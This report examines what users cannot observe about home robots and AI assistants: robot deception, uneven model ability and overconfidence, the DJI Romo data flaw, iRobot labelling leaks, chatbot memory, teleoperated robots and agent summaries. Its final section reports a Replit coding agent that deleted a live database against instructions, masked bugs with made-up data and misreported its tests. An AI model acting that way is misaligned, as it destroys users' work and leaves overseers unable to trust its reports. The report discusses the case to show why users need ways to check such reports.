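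Participants rated the secret filming the most deceptive and the least acceptable. The scenario a person read accounted for 35% of the variation in approval but only 6% of the variation in perceived deceptiveness. Participants thought the lie about the husband was about as deceptive as the complaint about soreness, yet on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the complaint. Most of those who justified the lie said it prevented harm or spared the woman's feelings. In the filming group, 58 people said nothing could justify the robot's behaviour, while 38 offered a reason such as security or checking the cleaning.

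Contrary to what Rosero and colleagues had expected, the philosophical dispute about superficial states did not make people less certain about the robot that complained of soreness. Between 20% and 23% of each group answered "not sure".

Participants also said whether they thought anyone besides the robot had behaved deceptively. About 80% of the filming group thought someone had. Of the 161 people in that group, 111 named the owner or manager of the house, and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. In each of the other two groups, at least three-quarters named nobody besides the robot. This is an imperfect measure of blame, because a person can consider someone responsible without calling them deceptive. The filming scenario also had an obvious suspect, since a rental house has an owner who might want to watch the guests.

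The study used only one written scenario for each kind of deception, so it is impossible to tell from the ratings whether people were judging the kind of deception or the particular story. The care robot lied to comfort a patient, while the shop robot's complaint led a colleague to call in someone else to carry the couch. People would probably have approved of external state deception much less if the scenario had been Danaher's diagnostic robot selling unnecessary treatment. In the group that read the filming scenario, only 60% named the recording when asked which behaviour they had been judging.

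The filming scenario does not fully fit Danaher's theory either. The robot cleans the house and nobody mentions its camera, but it gives no false signal such as averting its eyes. The guest has just arrived and has no friendship with the robot, so the strong disapproval cannot come from the broken loyalty that Danaher describes. People seem to object to secret filming by a machine even when they have no relationship with it.

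### Fluent language and uneven ability

A chatbot has no face, and its most humanlike feature is its language. Babel and colleagues sort machines into four levels by how human they claim to be. A level 0 machine makes no such claim. A level 1 machine has humanlike features but reminds people that it is a machine. A level 2 machine speaks as if it had aims of its own and does not correct anyone who believes it does. A level 3 machine claims emotions, desires or a lasting self. Babel and colleagues recommend level 1 for most uses, with statements such as "I am just a robot".

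The scale measures a machine's claims to be like a person, so a plain vacuum cleaner that films in secret could still be at level 0. A level 1 reminder also leaves out much of what a user needs to know. Someone who understands that a chatbot is a machine may still not know whether it can read the chart they just uploaded.

Fluent language encourages people to expect general competence. An accountant who explains a tax rule clearly can almost certainly add up the figures, and one who does not understand the rule will often hesitate or become vague. A language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right. Its skills also do not cluster as human skills do, so success at one task is weak evidence about a similar one. A model may solve a difficult equation typed as text and then misread the same equation in a photograph.

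A model may also answer a question correctly and then get it wrong on another try or when the wording changes slightly. This inconsistency makes it hard for users to learn which answers to check, and it makes one correct answer weaker evidence of ability than it would be from a person. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do a job has to test it on several versions of the job, more than once each.

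Even the results of careful testing can go out of date, because a provider can replace the model behind a chatbot while its name and chat window stay the same. Software developers can often choose a fixed version of a model, but someone using an app usually gets whatever the provider is running that day. If the provider does not announce the change, users have the difficult task of inferring it from the chatbot's answers.

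Suppose someone gives a model ten similar tasks a week, and an update lowers its success rate from 95% to 85%. The chance of at most one failure in a week was about 91% before the update. Afterwards it is

0.85¹⁰ + 10 × 0.15 × 0.85⁹ ≈ 54%.

In more than half of the weeks after the update, the user would see nothing unusual, although the failure rate had tripled.

Another approach is to ask the model whether it will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models predict their success on tasks and compared the predictions with the results. Every model they tested was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models improved from one generation to the next.

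A model can be overconfident and still give useful predictions. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks. It predicts an average chance of success of 85% for the 60 it completes and 72.5% for the 40 it fails, so its overall average is 80%, 20 points too high. A user who took these figures literally would rely on the model too much, but one who had compared its earlier predictions with the results could ignore the exact numbers and give it only the tasks it rated highest, checking the rest by hand.

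Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed through tasks with many steps. A user who asks an AI agent halfway through a long job whether it is going well may get a less reliable answer than at the start.

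## Why users cannot see what data a machine holds and who receives it

People can learn something about a machine's abilities by testing it, but no test of a robot will show where its recordings have gone, because copying an image on a distant server doesn't change the robot that took it. The owner can see where an image starts out and a few of the places it goes, but has to rely on what the company says about the rest.

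### The path of one image

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner photographs a hallway to avoid a shoe, and the image also shows a child standing behind the shoe. The table lists the steps the image may go through.

| Step | What happens | What the owner can observe | What the owner cannot see but the company can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The camera photographs the hallway | Where the robot is, and perhaps a recording light | How often it takes pictures and at what quality |
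| Processing on the robot | Software identifies the shoe | The robot steers around the shoe | Whether the robot then discards the image |
| Upload | The robot sends the image to a server | With the right equipment, the amount of data and its destination | What the data contains |
| Storage | The server keeps the image | Whatever the app displays | How many copies exist, and where |
| Access | An employee or contractor opens it | Nothing | Who opened it, when and why |
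| Training | A person labels the objects and a model learns from them | Nothing | Which models learned from the image |
| Deletion | The company removes the image | It disappears from the app | Whether backups or labelled copies remain |

A robot vacuum uses many of its images only to steer and then discards them, but the owner can't tell which ones. Someone who monitors their home network might see the vacuum send two megabytes to its maker, but that could be a photograph, a map or an error report. The encryption that hides the contents from eavesdroppers usually hides them from the owner too.

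Deletion is hard to check because the owner sees only the app. DJI, a Chinese drone maker that also sells the Romo robot vacuum, tells owners in *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* that they can delete footage at any time or have it cleared automatically every 14 days. Automatic clearing limits the damage from a break-in, since an intruder would find about two weeks of footage instead of a year's. But an empty list in the app doesn't show whether a contractor saved a copy. Sometimes the company doesn't know either, for example if the contractor took a screenshot. Deleting an image also doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it.

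The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, but they still depend on the company to search its own systems thoroughly.

### How one owner reached 7,000 vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. According to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, he used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, then wrote his own app. The app connected with his vacuum's token, a digital key that should have given him access only to his own data. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the servers instead treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

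On February 10, 2026, Azdoufal showed a reporter that he could collect data from other people's DJI devices. In nine minutes, his laptop catalogued 6,700 devices and collected more than 100,000 messages. Each vacuum was sending a message every three seconds, with details such as its serial number, the rooms it was cleaning and the obstacles it had met. The reporter gave him the serial number of a Romo vacuum that a colleague was reviewing. Azdoufal could tell that it was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home from another country.

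The evidence about cameras and microphones is less direct. Azdoufal said he had been able to watch and listen through other vacuums, and that he had tested this with a friend. The reporter did not see him look into a stranger's home, because DJI had restricted access to the cameras and microphones before the demonstration. DJI later accepted that the flaw could have allowed unauthorised access to live video.

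A server that holds many customers' data has to check that the person connecting is a real customer and that they are entitled to the data they request. DJI's server checked that Azdoufal's token was genuine but not whether the other vacuums were his. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, traced the fault to the message broker, the software that receives messages from all the devices and passes them on. The broker had no rules restricting each customer to messages from their own devices.

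Azdoufal said he could read everything as soon as he connected, while DJI said the vacuums had always encrypted what they sent. Both statements can be true, because encryption of this kind protects data on its way to the server but does not hide it from someone whose connection the server has already accepted.

Owners had no way to notice that Azdoufal could read their vacuums' floor plans. Each vacuum was sending its usual messages to DJI's server, and the server sent him the extra copy. Live video would have added traffic on the home network, but that traffic would still have gone to DJI, as it does when the owner watches from the office.

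Careful shoppers would have found the Romo's certificates reassuring. DJI lists three from 2025, before the flaw became public: one under a European standard for the security of connected devices, one for network protection and privacy under EU radio equipment rules, and the highest security rating from the testing company UL Solutions. DJI says these assessments covered matters such as default passwords, software updates and the device's own code, but the flaw was in how the server handled permissions.

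### DJI's account and the finder's

In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI wrote that a routine internal review found the flaw in late January and that two independent researchers then reported the same problem. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found it first. Nobody outside DJI can check this, because the evidence would be in the company's internal records.

An outsider could check DJI's claim that it had fixed the flaw, and the claim was wrong. On February 10, DJI told The Verge that it had resolved the issue the week before. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed the reporter thousands of vacuums still sending him messages. DJI then said that its first patch, on February 8, had not reached all its servers and that a second patch, on February 10, had completed the repair. By the next morning, Azdoufal could not reach any vacuum, including his own.

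Owners' main concern is whether anyone watched them. DJI told The Verge that unauthorised viewing was extremely rare and that nearly all the activity came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions." In its own post, DJI wrote that it had found no evidence of misuse and did not mention the exceptions. A demonstration can show that unauthorised access is possible, but only the server's logs could show who had gained access earlier, and owners cannot read those logs.

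Azdoufal had also found a way to view a Romo's video without its security PIN. DJI later told The Verge that it had fixed this flaw by late February. The company agreed to pay him $30,000 for one of his discoveries but did not specify which one.

Storing data in a particular country would not have prevented any of this. DJI stressed that it kept Romo data on American cloud servers, but Azdoufal accessed it from Barcelona. The security researcher Kevin Finisterre pointed out that a server's location also does not stop employees elsewhere from logging in.

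Keeping the data inside the home would be a stronger protection. Engadget's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* reported that in the last quarter of 2026 the Romo 2 would get a Local Data Mode, which cuts the app's internet connection so that photos and videos do not reach outside servers. An owner could partly verify this by checking that the vacuum sends no traffic to the internet. The mode would be less convenient, because watching the vacuum from the office normally requires a server between the app and the vacuum.

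### When the viewers have permission

Images can also reach strangers without any fault in the server. In 2022 MIT Technology Review revealed that pictures taken by iRobot's test vacuums had been posted on social media. The company had collected them from testers' homes and sent them to Scale AI, which hires contractors to label images for training. In one 2020 project, workers in Venezuela shared at least 15 of the images in online groups, including shots of a child and of a woman on the toilet. A permission check like the one DJI's server lacked would not have prevented this, because iRobot needed the labellers to see the images.

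iRobot replied that the people in the pictures were paid testers and employees who had signed consent agreements. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) examined copies of those agreements. Testers had accepted that iRobot could use their images for "machine learning and object detection" and that vetted outside companies could process their data. The forms the magazine saw never explicitly mentioned that other people would look at the images. iRobot's spokesman said that separate agreements for particular tests covered labelling.

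The vacuums also carried a prominent sticker with an accurate notice that they were recording video, but no information about who would watch it.

### What an AI assistant knows about its user

People type things into AI assistants that they would tell few others. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of survey respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. They rated it as more sensitive than the contents of emails but less sensitive than phone conversations.

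The current conversation is the easiest part of an assistant's knowledge to inspect because the user can scroll back through it. Many assistants also have a saved memory of short notes about the user, which the software stores outside the model and adds to later conversations when relevant. If the user connects an email account or a folder of files, the assistant may be able to search those too. It can also infer facts that appear in none of these places. For example, it could combine a clinic appointment in the calendar, a pharmacy receipt in the inbox and a question about sick pay, and conclude that the user is seriously ill.

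*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, who had requested their data under the GDPR and donated it. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries, of which only 84 (4%) followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they probably missed a few, but even several times as many would leave most entries without a request. OpenAI's documentation does state that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

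According to the same documentation, OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless asked. Dash and colleagues found that 7% of the entries, about 144, contained data in the GDPR's most protected categories, such as health or religion. Even if all 84 requests had been for entries of this kind, users would not have asked for about 60 of them. These counts are approximate because another language model sorted the entries, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time. More than half of the entries also described a person's inner life, such as one user's fear of failure in career decisions.

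ChatGPT saves memories that carry over from one chat to the next. Users can read and delete these memories, which gives them more access than a vacuum owner has to a labelling contractor's files, but they have to know that the memories exist. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China, all aged 27 or younger, about how they thought this kind of memory worked. The interviews centred on ChatGPT.

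| What some participants believed | How saved memory works |
|---|---|
| Memory lasts only as long as one chat | Saved notes remain available in later chats |
| Remembering means retraining the model on the user's chats | The software keeps notes separately and shows them to the model |
| The assistant extracts important points and stores them | This is roughly correct |
| "I don't know how it works" | |

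People who think memory ends with the chat may open a new one to get a clean start, but notes from earlier chats can carry over. The belief that memory works by retraining the model is wrong, but the worry behind it is reasonable because many developers also train models on users' chats. Technical knowledge did not guarantee a better answer, and one participant who worked in AI research had never used the feature. The study identifies mistakes people make, but it included too few interviews to show how common they are.

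Users also assume that assistants have access they lack. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) analysed conversations with a chatbot that could not use any tools. Some users wrote as if it could browse the web, run code, access files on their computer or recall earlier sessions. A person might therefore believe that an assistant can open a file when it cannot, while not realising that it has saved something private they told it.

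Connecting accounts is also difficult because the user has to decide in advance what the assistant may see. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), people chose which data an imaginary assistant could use for tasks such as planning a trip. They were mostly careful with sensitive data, but with harmless, unfamiliar items, such as the name of a workspace in the messaging service Slack, they shared more than the task required in 88.9% of cases, probably because they could not tell whether the assistant needed them.

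Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also struggled to tell from an agent's written reasoning which files it might open. In the accompanying survey, 62.6% called agents partly or conditionally transparent, and 57.9% wanted a lasting display of information or a log they could check. One interviewee asked for a fixed place to see which permissions were active and how the agent was using files. Most current assistants could offer this without any advance in AI, because the software already has to track which accounts it can reach.

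### What people want to know about a robot's data

In *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 American adults to find out what people would ask about a robot in their home. All the participants owned a smart home device and had used an AI chatbot. The researchers showed them the specification of a social robot with cameras, voice recognition, mapping and an internet connection. The robot was a composite of five products on sale, but the researchers presented it as real so that participants would take the questions seriously, and explained this afterwards.

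Almost all the participants expected trustworthy information about the robot's security and data practices. They wanted to know:

- what the robot collects, and what it infers from that
- what the company uses the data for
- who else receives it
- how the company protects it, and whether it has had breaches
- who in the household can get at it, and how to control this

When the interviewer asked about AI, about half of the participants also wanted to know which model the robot used and what data it had learned from. Most wanted the information through several channels, especially the packaging and a website. Some realised that the packaging has little room and expected to find the details online. A few wanted the robot itself to explain its data practices. Participants also wanted lights or sounds while the robot was recording, and a few wanted to review and delete what it had stored.

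In the Romo case, a label listing the intended recipients of the data would not have mentioned Azdoufal, because DJI never meant him to have it. Asking about the company's security record would have been more useful. According to DroneXL, Finisterre found in 2017 that DJI's developers had left server keys in publicly available code, and the keys gave him access to customers' flight logs and identity documents.

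Few participants in Bell's study worried about the robot's ability to move and map the home. Movement mattered more to respondents in the survey by Windl and colleagues, probably because the survey's descriptions drew attention to it. People who have never lived with a robot may not think of the bedroom until someone mentions it. One of Bell's participants described the problem by saying, "I wouldn't even know where to begin."

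Some participants were resigned to losing their privacy, and one described data collection as part of a "social contract" with technology companies. Another was reassured because she assumed that HIPAA, the American health privacy law, would cover a robot that helped with medical needs. It probably would not, because HIPAA binds healthcare providers, insurers and similar organisations. A robot that a family buys in a shop normally falls outside it, even if the robot reminds someone to take their pills.

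### Whether privacy policies already disclose this

Companies can answer that they already publish this information in a privacy policy, which anyone can read before buying, and that anyone who clicks "agree" has accepted its terms. If this defence were sound, owners who don't know where their images go would have chosen not to find out.

Written terms inform users only if they read them, and some of iRobot's testers did not. One admitted to skimming the terms and missing the part about sharing video and images with a third party. Length does not fully explain this. The main agreement was about 1,300 words, which takes five to six minutes to read at a normal pace, although testers also had several other forms to sign.

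Many of the testers who contacted MIT Technology Review, including some who said they had read the whole agreement, did not understand what would happen to their data. They had volunteered to test new technology and several worked in the industry, so ordinary customers would probably do no better. However, most of the testers who came forward were upset, and they may not represent the rest. One who worked in IT for a bank said he had understood that people would label the videos, and he thought iRobot had disclosed this responsibly. He said he was not an average user, and he already knew how companies train AI. He still objected to a system that let a contractor export the images.

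Users who read a chatbot developer's privacy policies in full may still not learn what happens to their data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) analysed 28 documents from six chatbot developers. The developers often wrote that they "may" do something with users' data, so readers could not tell whether they did it. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training on them. Other developers may do the same, but customers could not tell from their policies.

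Even a complete and clear policy describes only what a company intends to do, so no policy could have warned Romo owners about a missing permission check. Only the person who accepts a policy agrees to it, so the child in the hallway has not consented to anything. As the privacy advocate Albert Fox Cahn told MIT Technology Review, one person's signature has to count as consent for everyone in the home.

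Policies are more useful for holding a company to its promises than for finding out what it does with data. One iRobot tester, an engineer who had tried out more than 50 products, thought the company had broken its agreement, and he could point to the section where it promised to hold its contractors to strict confidentiality. Without that section, he could still have complained, but he could not have cited a commitment iRobot had made.

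Information shown while people use a product may work better than a document they accept beforehand. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a small study of a chatbot with a privacy panel that people used while writing messages. Seven participants said it had made them think more about privacy or become more careful about what they sent. One had not realised "how much data I was feeding the chatbots" until the task required censoring it. Some of this caution may have worn off after the study. Such a panel also works only before the user sends a message. After that, the company's own records are the only evidence of who has seen it.

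## Why actions out of sight and remote operators go unnoticed

Copying an image on a distant server changes nothing in the home, but most of what a robot does with its hands leaves a visible result, such as a glass in the cupboard or in the bin. An owner who was in another room sees only that result, which could have come about in several ways. The robot may have picked up the glass at the first attempt or dropped it twice on the carpet. It may have worked alone, or an employee in California may have been moving its arms.

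### What people miss from the next room

People can easily follow what a robot is doing when it works in front of them. If it heads for the wrong shelf, they see the mistake and can tell it to stop. When the robot leaves the room, these cues disappear. *Bridging the Awareness Gap* (Zhao, Duggi and Yuan, 2026) calls this the "state awareness gap". The person waiting can't tell whether the robot is on its way back or stuck behind a chair. They learn of a failure only when the robot gives up, and if a second attempt succeeds, they never learn that the first one failed.

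Engineers often hide retries on purpose, because few people want a message every time a gripper slips. But retries are also evidence of how reliable the robot is. A robot that needs four attempts to pick up a plastic bottle still does its job, but if it needs four attempts with a wine glass, it may break the glass.

Zhao and colleagues tested the alternative with 30 adults. Each participant asked aloud for water, chips or fruit, and a Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with a telescoping arm, fetched the item from a separate room. Everyone did this twice, once without progress reports and once with them, and the order varied between participants. The reports came from Pepper, a humanoid robot that stayed beside the participant, spoke updates aloud and showed progress on a tablet. They used seven states:

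| State | What it means |
|---|---|
| Idle | The robot is waiting for a task |
| Navigating | It is moving towards a location |
| Searching | It is looking for the object |
| Grasping | It is trying to pick the object up |
| Failed | It has detected a problem with movement or handling |
| Recovering | It is trying to put the problem right |
| Delivering | It is bringing the object back |

The states changed only at milestones in the task, such as reaching the shelf or closing the gripper on the object. Zhao and colleagues chose these states over raw sensor readings, which they thought would overwhelm people. The list is easy to understand, but "failed" covers only failures the robot detects. If it knocked over a vase without detecting it, Pepper would still announce the delivery.

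### What the reports changed

The main results are below. Participants gave the last four ratings on a five-point scale.

| Measure (average) | No reports | Live reports | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the robot set off | 33 s | 50 s | Yes |
| Time carrying out the task | 163 s | 137 s | Yes |
| Total time | 196 s | 187 s | No |
| Attempts to grasp the object | 2.20 | 1.78 | No |
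| Successful deliveries | 86.7% | 90.0% | No |
| Time spent attending to the task | 15.8% | 84.6% | Yes |
| Understanding of the robot | 3.12 | 4.31 | Yes |
| Dependability | 3.36 | 4.18 | Yes |
| Engagement | 3.08 | 4.45 | Yes |
| Enjoyment | 3.24 | 4.36 | Yes |

Asked which version they preferred, 83% of participants chose the one with reports, 10% chose the one without, and 7% had no preference.

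In the silent version, people in the next room were unaware of most of the failed grasps. The robot averaged 2.20 grasps per errand over 30 errands, or 66 in total. Even if one grasp succeeded on every errand, at least 36 failed. The people learned of only four failures, when errands ended without a delivery.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the reports did not slow the robot down overall. The total time was 9 seconds shorter with reports, with a margin of error of about 16 seconds either way, so the data are consistent with anything from 25 seconds shorter to 7 seconds longer. The robot ran the same software both times but happened to need more grasps when it was silent, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this lengthened those errands. If the number of grasps had been equal, the reports would probably have added about 16 seconds, the extra time people spent confirming their request at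 the start.

The largest effect was the rise in attention, which the researchers measured by coding from video how long people were turned towards things relevant to the task. Participants attended for roughly 26 of 163 seconds without reports and 116 of 137 seconds with them. The rise is hard to interpret because people had little to turn towards without reports, while Pepper gave them a talking robot and a moving display. Zhao and colleagues count this attention as engagement, which is fair for a two-minute laboratory task. At home it could be a nuisance, since people send a robot for the laundry so they can do something else. The researchers suggest testing lighter designs, such as one that notifies people only of failures.

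Participants who received reports also decided whether the robot retried. When the silent robot failed, it tried again on its own. When the reporting robot failed, Pepper told the participant what had gone wrong and asked whether to try again, and the robot waited for the answer. The two versions therefore differed in control as well as visibility, although Zhao and colleagues write that they differed only in what the robot communicated. The experiment can't show which of these changes people liked.

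This matters most for the dependability rating, which combined how reliable the robot seemed with how much in control participants felt. The rating was 0.82 points higher with reports, although the robot was about equally reliable, delivering 27 times out of 30 with reports and 26 times without. If the rating rose because participants felt more in control, they were right, but if it rose because they thought the robot was more reliable, the reports had raised their trust without a good reason. Testing a version that reported failures and then retried without asking would help to separate these explanations.

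The study also did not test whether a second robot was needed to deliver the reports. Zhao and colleagues argue that Pepper's physical presence gave people a sense of company that a phone could not, but no participant received the same updates on a phone. For most households that can afford one robot, a phone notification would cost much less than a second robot.

### When a person is steering

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance, usually seeing through its cameras. A robot could report all seven of Zhao's states and its owner might still not know it was being teleoperated, because a robot can be "grasping" whether its own software or someone wearing a headset is controlling it.

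1X's plan for NEO depends on remote operators. In *NEO Home Robot*, the company's launch announcement, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised that NEO would open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. For chores it does not know, owners can schedule a 1X Expert. According to The Jerusalem Post, the owner's app determines when an operator can take control and for which tasks. 1X promises that nobody can take control without the owner's approval.

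Once connected, the operator sees through NEO's cameras and hears through its microphones. BGR reported that the operators would work from 1X's California headquarters. 1X's own descriptions are less clear about how much the operators do. Its product page says that an Expert can "remotely supervise" NEO's actions, and Jang and colleagues write that the Expert will "guide it through unknown tasks". BGR describes an employee who takes over and operates the robot. An owner who reads "supervise" may picture someone watching the software fold shirts, when the person in the headset may be folding them.

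NEO's ear rings, as BGR described them, glow blue when an operator has permission to take over, even if none is connected. If an owner approves a two-hour session and the operator works for only 20 minutes, the light would stay blue for the other 100 minutes, when there may be nobody watching. People who see it blue that often will probably stop paying attention to it. They would learn more from a light that came on only while video was leaving the house.

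The owner is also not there to see the light during many sessions. 1X advertises that owners can schedule chores and come home to a cleaner house, so the ears may glow blue in an empty living room while the owner is at work. That owner has to rely on the app, while a teenager who comes home early, or a cleaner who has no access to the app, has only the light.

The remote operator can also be the robot's owner rather than an employee. According to 1X's product page, owners can pilot NEO from anywhere in the world with the app and a virtual-reality device. A guest or partner who knows that 1X needs approval for its own sessions might reasonably assume that nobody is watching at other times, even while the owner is watching from a hotel room. 1X does not state on the page whether the ear rings change colour when the owner is the pilot.

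### What the owner can refuse

Owners can decline a session or end one that has begun. Oitzman (2025) reported from the launch, in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*, that they can also set "no-go" zones that the robot will not enter and have it blur people's faces. According to 1X's FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, owners can also opt out of letting the company use their data to improve NEO.

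Each of these safeguards protects less than its name suggests. A no-go zone limits where the robot can stand, but its wide-angle cameras can still see into a bedroom from the hallway if the door is open. Blurring faces doesn't hide voices, so an operator who hears a family arguing can still tell who is shouting. Refusing operators altogether protects the most, but the owner gives up every chore that NEO can't do by itself. The Jerusalem Post reported that Børnich, 1X's chief executive, had admitted that human operators would do most of the work at first, so an owner who refused them would have paid $20,000 for a robot that could initially do little besides open the door.

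Defenders of remotely operated home robots point out that people already let housekeepers and plumbers into their homes. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, Crowe (2025) urges 1X to embrace the idea of a remote maid, because it could be useful years before a fully autonomous robot is. He reports that Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the driverless-car company Cruise, compared the idea to Airbnb and Uber, which also raised privacy worries but became ordinary.

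The comparison with a housekeeper suits the work a remote operator does, but it fails here because a housekeeper is visible. The family knows when she has arrived, which room she is in and when she has left, and they adjust what they say and wear without thinking about it. A remote operator has the same view of the home and gives none of those cues. Crowe wants 1X to be upfront about when someone is controlling the robot and also to protect the operator's anonymity. Both requests are reasonable, but the family would then know when someone is there without ever knowing who.

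### How many robots are in homes, and how much they do alone

Humanoid robots are selling quickly, but mostly not to households. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026 suggests that few humanoid robots went to homes. 杨 (2026) reported in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* that about 22,000 shipped in those six months. Entertainment, research, education and data collection took more than 60% of them, guiding visitors and shoppers 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehouses 5%. That leaves about 3% at most, or fewer than 700 robots, for every other use, including homes. The number in homes could be higher, because some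 robots bought for entertainment or education may be used there.

The best-known home robots had barely arrived. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming" on November 3, although some 1X employees were already using its detached head at home as a voice assistant. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla now aims to deliver its Optimus robot to customers in late 2027 and blames the delay on the robot's hands, durability and AI.

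It is harder to establish how much a home humanoid does unaided than how many there are. BGR put NEO's limit at tasks of about 30 seconds. 1X later said in a press release that NEO could "generate and execute actions across countless scenarios". Buyers can't work out from either claim how often a stranger will need to connect. As the first deliveries approached, OODA Loop reported that 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch. Once the robots are in use, 1X will be able to count the share of chores that its operators finish. If it published that percentage every month, buyers could judge NEO's autonomy better than they could from any video.

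### Advising a car and moving an arm

Remote staff sometimes advise a machine without controlling it. The driverless taxi company Waymo described this arrangement, which it calls fleet response, in a 2024 post. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones that could be closing either of two lanes, it can send a question to a remote worker. The worker looks at the camera views, then answers or proposes a path. The car's software controls the steering and brakes throughout and can reject the suggestion.

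A smooth Waymo ride therefore gives a passenger some evidence of how well the software drives, even if a person advised it remotely. An owner can't judge NEO's software the same way from a neatly folded shirt, because a teleoperator may have controlled the folding while the robot contributed only its motors and balance. If the connection drops, the car can still brake for a pedestrian, but a teleoperated robot holding a glass needs another program to control its arm.

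A passenger can't see how often remote staff help the car. Vogt, who was then running Cruise, wrote in November 2023 that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, after *The New York Times* had reported frequent interventions by staff. At 4%, an hour of driving would include 2.4 minutes of help. Those minutes are likely to fall in the hardest parts of the journey, where a passenger would most want to know what the software can do.

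### What a demonstration leaves out

Most people have seen humanoid robots only on video, where it is even harder to tell who is in control. A robot that folds a shirt on camera may be running its own software, repeating movements that engineers programmed in advance, or following an operator, and the folding can look the same in all three cases. The video shows that the robot can fold a shirt by itself only if its own software is in control. If an operator is in control, the video shows that the robot's hands are good enough for the job. If the movements were programmed, it shows that the robot can repeat them as long as the shirt lies where the engineers put it.

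1X's launch video for NEO drew nearly 30 million views by the company's count, according to Gizmodo. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid 'Robot' Housekeeper* (2025) quotes Stern's review for *The Wall Street Journal*, for which she saw the robot in person. NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher, with a human operator controlling it through a headset. 1X had disclosed in its launch announcement that operators were involved in Expert sessions, but someone who watched only the video would not have learned how much of NEO's housework depended on them.

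In July 2026, 1X showed NEO's new hands screwing in a light bulb, assembling Lego and picking grapes. 钟 (2026) reported in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, citing *WIRED*, that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely. That is a legitimate way to demonstrate the hands, but a viewer who took it as a demonstration of intelligence would have credited the robot with an ability it had not shown, which is close to what Danaher calls superficial state deception.

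A label such as "remotely operated" in the corner of the picture would fix this at almost no cost. A label reading "autonomous" would help less than people might expect, because it leaves out the failed takes. Suppose a robot folds a shirt successfully 20% of the time and the company films ten attempts. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

The company would very likely have a genuine, unedited video of success from a robot that fails four times out of five. As with the hidden retries, viewers need to know the number of attempts as well as the result. Crowe complained in November 2025 that most demonstrations were polished snippets and that nobody had shown a humanoid doing the laundry from emptying the pockets to putting the clothes away. A long continuous shot is harder to get by picking the best of many attempts, because every step has to work in the same take.

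### Agents that report in summaries

An AI agent's actions can go unseen even when its user is sitting in front of the screen, because it opens files, runs commands and visits websites faster than anyone can read. If an agent's commands and their results came to 3,000 words a minute, a person reading 240 words a minute would need twelve and a half hours to read one hour's work. Nobody does this for a routine job. The user reads the summary at the end and, much like someone who hears a robot moving about next door and then receives a bottle of water, learns the outcome without seeing how the machine reached it.

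Hidden retries can also matter more with a software agent than with a robot. A robot that misses a bottle usually leaves it where it was, but an agent whose first attempt goes wrong may already have sent an email or overwritten a file. A summary that describes only the successful attempt leaves that out.

A summary can also be false. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent had also covered up bugs with made-up data and false reports, and had misreported its test results. The agent reported that the database could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

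The account of the false reports is Lemkin's own, and a single case from 2025 can't show how often current agents misreport their work. It does show that users need a way to check an agent's reports for themselves. Lemkin discovered that the agent was wrong about the database by trying the restoration himself. He didn't discover the bugs it had covered up until he looked at the application's behaviour. A user who read only the agent's messages would have believed that the tests were fine and the data was gone.

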